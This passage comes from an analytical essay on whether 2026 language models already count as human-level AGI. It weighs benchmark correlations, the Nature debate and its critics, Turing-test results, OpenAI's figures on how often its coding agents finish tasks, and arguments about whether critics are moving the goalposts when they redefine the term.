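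Language models are a better case than the 2003 program, though. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) treated 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 as if they were people taking 14 tests. For every pair of tests with enough data to compare, models that did well on one tended to do well on the other, with an average correlation of 0.82. Across five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, a single underlying score accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models, compared with the usual 40 to 60% among people.

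So a language model's test score carries some information about its other abilities. But Krakauer gives some mundane reasons for the pattern. Later models are better at everything, they train on overlapping text, and their developers try to raise scores on the same well-known tests. The pattern may also be weakening. On a set of four tests, the single score accounted for 92% of the variation among models released in the year to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from just four models. If abilities are becoming less correlated, the rule for combining them will matter more.

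Correlations like these also compare models with one another, so they give little evidence of how any model compares with a person. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*, but both scored zero for storing memories.

### The case in *Nature*

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, February 2026), four academics from philosophy, linguistics and computer science made the best-known argument for a position like Demski's. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and conclude that current language models have it.

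Johnson, writing for UC San Diego, lists four things the article does not require of a general intelligence: perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like way of thinking, and superintelligence. No individual person has the first two. Chen and his co-authors describe three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation and literacy. The next includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any human achieves. They say that leading models have reached the lower two levels, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

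This is a good reply to anyone who compares one model with the whole human race. It supports Demski's original claim less well, because much of the expert-level evidence came after March 2024. The article also leaves open how much a serious gap should count. A standard of "almost all" tasks is stricter than Demski's "most", but a model could meet it while lacking something that nearly every job requires.

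Part of the evidence for the lowest level is a Turing test, in which people try to tell a machine from a human by exchanging text messages. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a study with nearly 500 participants. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a model at the same time, for five minutes in the main experiments and fifteen in a replication, and then said which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5 over the real human 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

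The researchers had told GPT-4.5 to play a character with a particular writing style. Without that instruction, its success rate fell to 36%. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 21%, slightly below the 23% for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. GPT-4o can write working programs while ELIZA can do almost nothing, so the test is evidently a poor measure of a system's abilities. Ben Bergen, who co-wrote the study, said that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and that the successful models won by making the kinds of mistakes a person makes.

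Chen and his co-authors' case does not depend on this one result, but critics also objected to relying on test performance in general. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expand on a short reply they published in *Nature*. They argue that tests isolate narrow skills, that developers train models on similar material, and that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. They compare the models to pigeons, which can learn to pick out photographs containing people, including ones they have never seen, without any flexible ability to reason.

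The pigeons show that one impressive skill proves little, but a language model has thousands of skills. Marcus also co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, which itself relies on test performance. However, the paper tells evaluators to go beyond fixed question sets and check whether a model still succeeds when they rephrase the questions.

In a more damaging example, Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment on judging the reliability of news sources, in which models often reached the same final ratings as people. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold a firm judgement, while models tended to answer confidently. A test that marked only the final ratings would miss this difference, which is one of performance as well as process, because someone who relies on a rating needs to know when it is a guess.

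The pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci (2026) made a different objection in *AI and the human mind*, also published in *Nature*. He argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of what they do. He says we do have another explanation for language models, which is that engineers optimised them to predict tokens. He would accept a claim of AGI only if a system's behaviour went beyond what its known mechanism could explain.

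If understanding how a machine works counted against its intelligence, it would be very hard for any machine to qualify, because engineers always know something about how they built it. Knowing that a model predicts tokens doesn't tell us whether it will solve a given problem. People would not become less intelligent if neuroscientists completely explained the human brain.

In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin similarly argued that an enormous look-up table, with a stored reply to every possible message, could pass any test taken at a keyboard without being intelligent. He concluded that it matters how a system produces its answers. This is a reasonable objection to calling a model intelligent based on its behaviour alone. It has less force against calling a model human-level, which here refers to how well a system performs,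 because the look-up table would perform at human level on text tasks.

Daniel Story found an inconsistency in how Chen and his co-authors define general intelligence. They measure it by the tasks that humans can do, but when critics mention tasks that need a body, they call the demand biased towards humans. They cite Stephen Hawking, whose physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, thought Chen and his co-authors had been too quick to dismiss the view that general intelligence requires forming one's own goals. They had compared language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could count as intelligent even if it only answered when asked. Demski avoids the inconsistency by limiting his claim to text. Not forming its own goals is less of a problem for an oracle than for an employee, who has to notice what needs doing.

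The blog post *Turing cycles* gives the most sensible answer to the article's title. Human-level intelligence is a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so transformers have reached it in one sense and not in another. The 2026 models are clearly human-level when compared with one ordinary person on short text tasks. If the standard is to match competent adults in every mental ability, the models' weakness in lasting memory is enough for them to fall short.

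### From test questions to paid work

Employers pay for completed work, so results on real tasks are a useful check on test scores. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, gives figures on how the company's own researchers use AI agents, which are models that can carry out a series of steps with software tools. Most adults would fail completely at these researchers' job, so the comparison is with experts.

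The main figures are in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). All of the success rates are estimates.

| Work given to agents | Finished without human help |
|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours, March 2026 | 23% |
| The same, October 2026 | 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours, March 2026 | 13% |
| The same, October 2026 | 35% |
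| Monitoring training runs for problems, August to October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code that runs models for users, August to October 2026 | 25% |

The agents finished 35% of the longer tasks. They would have finished about 21% if each longer task were two of the shorter ones in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success. One likely explanation is that agents are good at some kinds of work and bad at others, whatever the length, as the large difference between monitoring and coding also suggests. Another is that researchers hand over long tasks only when they expect them to go well.

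OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise since March cannot be attributed to better models alone. The 46% is also hard to compare with human performance, because a skilled researcher would not finish every task unaided either. Agents are still clearly valuable. In a hypothetical survey that EconoTimes describes, the median researcher would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents.

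Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite studies from 2023 in which AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical occupations, and a 2025 estimate that AI will raise economy-wide productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Both are weak evidence about current models. The task studies predate today's agents. A technology's effect on productivity depends on its cost and how quickly firms reorganise around it, so a system could be as capable as an average office worker for years before productivity statistics reflected it.

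Even OpenAI's results are far from showing that agents can do a researcher's whole job, which is closer to what Nilsson's employment test requires. The success rates cover tasks that a researcher has already chosen, defined and handed over, and the researcher still has to decide what to do with the results. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI says "humans are still central to AI development".

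## Does denying the claim move the goalposts?

Moving the goalposts means replacing a criterion after something has met it, without a good independent reason. Demski says he would be doing this himself if he now denied that GPT-4 is human-level AGI, because calling it that fits a definition he "might have been perfectly happy with" in 2014. He expects the same is true of many others. He is most impatient with people who rule GPT-4 out because it can't write a coherent series of novels or carry out a big engineering project by itself, which most humans can't do either.

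In his dialogue with Tsvi, Demski wrote that "goalposts need to be moved sometimes", but he worries about how people choose the new ones. "Creativity" and "fluid intelligence" can be defined in many ways, and someone who defines them after seeing what the models can do may just pick whatever the models haven't done yet and call it fundamental. He compared this to "god of the gaps" arguments, which credit God with whatever science has not yet explained.

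### When the charge is fair

Demski doesn't specify when it is fair to accuse someone of moving the goalposts, but three conditions seem reasonable: the person stated a criterion for AGI beforehand, a machine met it, and the person then replaced it only because a machine had met it. The criterion must be the person's own, because a researcher can reject someone else's old standard without being inconsistent.

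The Turing test looks like the clearest case of moving the goalposts. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) calls it the primary benchmark for machine intelligence since 1950, and says that GPT-4.5's success at it barely made the news. The article also cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that when machines acquire an ability once thought uniquely human, people dismiss it as merely mechanical.

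But Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test in 2005, twenty years before GPT-4.5's result, so he can't have been reacting to it. It is also reasonable to distrust the test for reasons other than human pride, since ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, slightly outscored GPT-4o on it. The charge of moving the goalposts fits anyone who accepted the Turing test until 2025 and then lost interest without saying why, but not people who denied in early 2024 that GPT-4 was AGI, since GPT-4.5 did not exist yet.

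Nilsson's own criterion, which he stated in 2005, is easier to judge. It requires a machine that can learn any job people do for pay, and no machine can do that yet. Someone who denies on these grounds that AGI exists has not moved the goalposts. Demski could argue that the standard is too high, but that is a separate objection.

Byrnes published his definition in March 2024, well after ChatGPT, but he doesn't seem to have abandoned an easier criterion in order to exclude language models, and his demand for autonomous learning has a precedent from 2007. He wants a word for the future system because he expects it to matter far more than the internet or even the industrial revolution, and because he thinks most people who try to picture future AI just picture a ChatGPT that makes fewer mistakes and writes better essays. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he writes about "ASI" instead, and predicts that it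 will come from a very different kind of AI than language models. Demski objects to people changing the criterion for "AGI" while keeping the word, and Byrnes has apparently done the reverse.

### Was there an agreed meaning to abandon?

Some LessWrong users go further than Demski and say that AGI had a settled meaning by 2010. They say a machine that could play chess, discuss the game and then change the subject would have met that definition, and that language models met it around 2021. They argue that people now use "AGI" for what they once called "seed AI", meaning AI that improves itself.

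The written record doesn't show that "AGI" had a settled meaning. Goertzel and Pennachin described it loosely and set no threshold, and models still fail Nilsson's test, the clearest standard from the period. So the charge of moving the goalposts can't apply to the field as a whole, though it can apply to individuals who had a definite criterion in mind.

The related claim that models are already weakly superintelligent, because they beat the average person on IQ tests, has even less support. In 1997, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence by comparison with the best human brains in practically every field, not the average person.

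It is hard to find out what individuals would have said. In *AGI is Here* (2026), a LessWrong post, a programmer named Gordon judges Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 by four criteria that he thinks he would "probably" have given in 2018. An AGI would have to reason about new things, plan actions nobody had envisioned, achieve goals (including ones it set itself), and be flexible enough to attempt most human tasks. He considers the first three met and the fourth debatable, since neither model can make a peanut butter sandwich, and he calls the models "minimum viable AGI". Even an honest reconstruction eight years later is weak evidence of what somebody believed, and Demski's appeal to his 2014 self has the same problem.

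Marcus, in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, says that others are the ones redefining AGI, so that they can declare victory. His definition, from May 2023, requires intelligence as flexible, general, resourceful and reliable as a human's, and he says he hasn't changed it since. He adds that Goertzel and Legg both approved it. This is awkward for Demski, who wanted to leave the definition to researchers like them. But they approved it two months after GPT-4 came out, so we can't infer what they would have accepted before then. None of the five requirements that Pennachin and Goertzel listed in 2007 mentions reliability.

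Marcus is right that some definitions have become easier to meet. He cites a report in The Information that Microsoft and OpenAI were considering defining AGI as $100 billion in profits, and points out that Apple's iPhone would have qualified long ago. Emory University (2025) describes some major labs as redefining AGI to mean a program that performs at least as well as human experts at specific tasks. AI already does that, but so did Deep Blue, and researchers introduced the term "AGI" to exclude such systems.

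He is less convincing when he counts OpenAI's charter as a later redefinition. OpenAI published the charter's definition, systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", in 2018. That was five years before Marcus wrote his, and Nilsson's test is even older.

### The missing update

The best defence of changing a criterion is in an earlier essay by Tsvi, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. When language models turned out to do impressive things, people rightly concluded that somebody had invented a surprisingly general machine. Tsvi thinks they should also have concluded that those things take less general intelligence than they had believed. He calls this the "missing update".

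Tsvi says that a person who talks fluently about category theory almost certainly has a feel for the mathematical objects. They can recognise the same structure in an unfamiliar setting, or say what would change if an object lost one of its properties. He says we can't infer the same of language models, because developers optimise them for tasks that are short, easy to score and well represented in the data. A model can therefore talk fluently without that understanding.

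Bayes' theorem makes the argument easier to follow. Let G mean that a system is general in the sense somebody cares about, and X that it converses fluently on almost any subject:

$$P(G \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(X \mid G)\,P(G) + P(X \mid \neg G)\,P(\neg G)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone in 2014 thought a future system had a 10% chance of being general. They also thought a general system would have a 90% chance of conversing fluently, and any other system a 1% chance. Seeing fluent conversation should then raise their estimate that the system is general from 10% to about 91%, so they might have offered conversation as a test of AGI. If they later learn that a system without generality has a 30% chance of conversing fluently, the same evidence should raise their estimate only to 25%. That is still higher than 10%, but they should stop using conversation as the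 test.

This is a bad excuse if they changed 0.01 to 0.3 only because they dislike the conclusion, since that is moving the goalposts. It is a better one if they made the change because the system talks well about category theory and then makes basic mistakes when applying it, which is independent evidence. The standard precedent is chess, which people treated as a proxy for thinking until Deep Blue won.

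Demski told Tsvi that he definitely agreed with "something like this". In 2016 he had privately given a 50% chance that deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, was the right approach to AGI. If it was, he expected AGI to come first in language, with a lot of stored knowledge and much less ability to reason from scratch. When this more or less happened, he was surprised and confused, and concluded that his real confidence had been lower. He had expected this level of fluency to come with much more "actual understanding". That admission weakens his appeal to 2014, since he may have been happy with the old definition partly because he thought a machine that met it would also have that understanding.

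He replied that there might be no missing update. Early cars and aeroplanes also fell short of what people had imagined, and the missing capabilities came later. Perhaps people were right that understanding goes with fluency, and their only mistake was expecting both to arrive at once. He concluded from the surprise that AI advances more through small steps and larger scale, and less through once-a-century insights, than he used to think. He says that when he considers what language models can't do, he thinks of ways to do it that build on them.

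This is a reasonable forecast, but it doesn't settle whether current models are AGI. If understanding arrives later, earlier models lacked it, and someone who cared about understanding all along was right not to call them AGI. Demski's warning about cherry-picking is the better reply, because Tsvi himself says that the abilities he cares about take a long time to show and are hard to score. It is hard to establish that a machine has such abilities, so a skeptic can easily keep denying that it does. Demski was right to ask whether Tsvi could turn his view into concrete predictions, such as results on a test of new analogies, and anyone who proposes a new criterion should be asked the same.

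### Uneven abilities as a reason for new criteria

People wrote the old criteria with humans in mind, and humans who are good at one intellectual task tend to be good at others. Models can be far better than most people at mathematics and still fail at ordinary work, so a model may meet an old criterion while offering little of what the criterion's proponents wanted from AGI.

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, defended revision on these grounds in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He said that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. Developers had overcome what he had taken to be the main obstacles, including general understanding, few-shot learning and reasoning, yet the models still could not do most jobs. He concluded that there was more to intelligence and labour than he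 had realised, and that his old definition of AGI had been too narrow. His new definition was something like the ability to automate 95% of knowledge jobs completely.

By his own account, Patel changed his standard after models had come close to it or passed it, but he did so because a prediction about jobs had failed. Part of his evidence was that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he put AI companies' revenue about four orders of magnitude below that. Revenue has grown quickly since. Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Fortune reported that November in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*. A full year at that rate would still be less than 1% of $10 trillion.

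Patel also predicted that by 2030 he would be saying the same thing again, with new items on the list of what was missing. This would be a bad sign if he also kept changing the 95% figure. If the figure stays fixed, he is only revising his guesses about what it takes to reach it, and anyone can check whether AI has done so. He has since become more optimistic about the date, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) he expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

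One commenter on *AGI is Here* took a much stricter view of uneven abilities, arguing that an AI system is narrow if it can't do even one computer task that a typical human can, because "general" has to mean no exceptions. By this standard, a model that failed at a single ordinary task would count as narrow, like a spam filter. The term "AGI" would also be very hard to apply, since somebody can nearly always find another exception.

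### What the choice of word changes

Suppose somebody asks Demski and Tsvi whether AGI will exist by 2030. Their answers depend heavily on the definition.

| What "AGI" means | Answer |
|---|---|
| AI that is quite general, in contrast to narrow AI (Demski's usage) | Demski: it already exists |
| AI that does almost anything better than humans can (Demski's "ASI") | Demski: 60%, as Tsvi cites it, though he later lowered his estimate |
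| AI that transforms the world as humanity has, by working out how to work things out (Tsvi's usage) | Tsvi: under 4% from what AI companies are doing now |

A survey that asked only about "AGI" could record 100% for Demski and 4% for Tsvi. If Demski's 60% figure for ASI is used instead, vocabulary would account for 40 of the 96 points between them. The other 56 are almost entirely a real disagreement about the future, though Demski warned that swapping "ASI" for Tsvi's term was "not a totally safe translation". In an earlier essay, Tsvi gave a 3–10% chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years, with a median of about 2075. That forecast would look absurd under Demski's definition, by which AGI already exists.

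Keeping the old sense of "AGI", as Demski does, preserves the ordinary meaning of "general" and leaves "ASI" free to name the dangerous system. But *The Easiest Way to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay from DeepLearning.AI, an AI education company, warns that when someone redefines a familiar term, people who haven't heard about the change will understand an announcement in the older sense. The warning applies to Demski as well as to companies with definitions that are easy to meet, because someone who thinks of AGI as a machine that can do everything a person can will misunderstand "AGI is here", however carefully Demski has defined it.

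Reserving "AGI" for a future system, as Byrnes did in 2024, avoids that misunderstanding and keeps attention on systems that may come later. But people mean different future systems by the term, and it no longer marks the large difference between a chatbot and a chess engine.

Several commenters on *AGI is Here* would rather stop arguing about the word. One compared the question to asking which way a house is, which makes sense from across the city but not from inside the house. Another preferred "transformative AI", as Demski does for AI that changes the course of history, and split it into thresholds, including a model that can replace a junior remote worker and one that can copy itself to another server and earn enough to keep running. A third suggested telling people what AI could do three years ago, last year and last month, since that is alarming enough whether or not they agree on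 a definition. Morris and colleagues' graded levels are a compromise that keeps the word but makes speakers say how capable they think a system is. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Morris says people appreciate a practical, empirical definition of such a controversial concept.

Dropping the term "AGI" seems best for forecasts, because a question that names tasks and a date doesn't need it. In everyday use, Demski's pair of terms works well enough among people who know what he means by them. Microsoft and OpenAI can't drop the word as easily, because they wrote it into a contract. Scientific American reports that under their October 2025 agreement, Microsoft keeps special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI says it has reached AGI, and has rights to later models through 2032. A panel of experts must verify any such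 announcement, so it will first have to decide what the word means.
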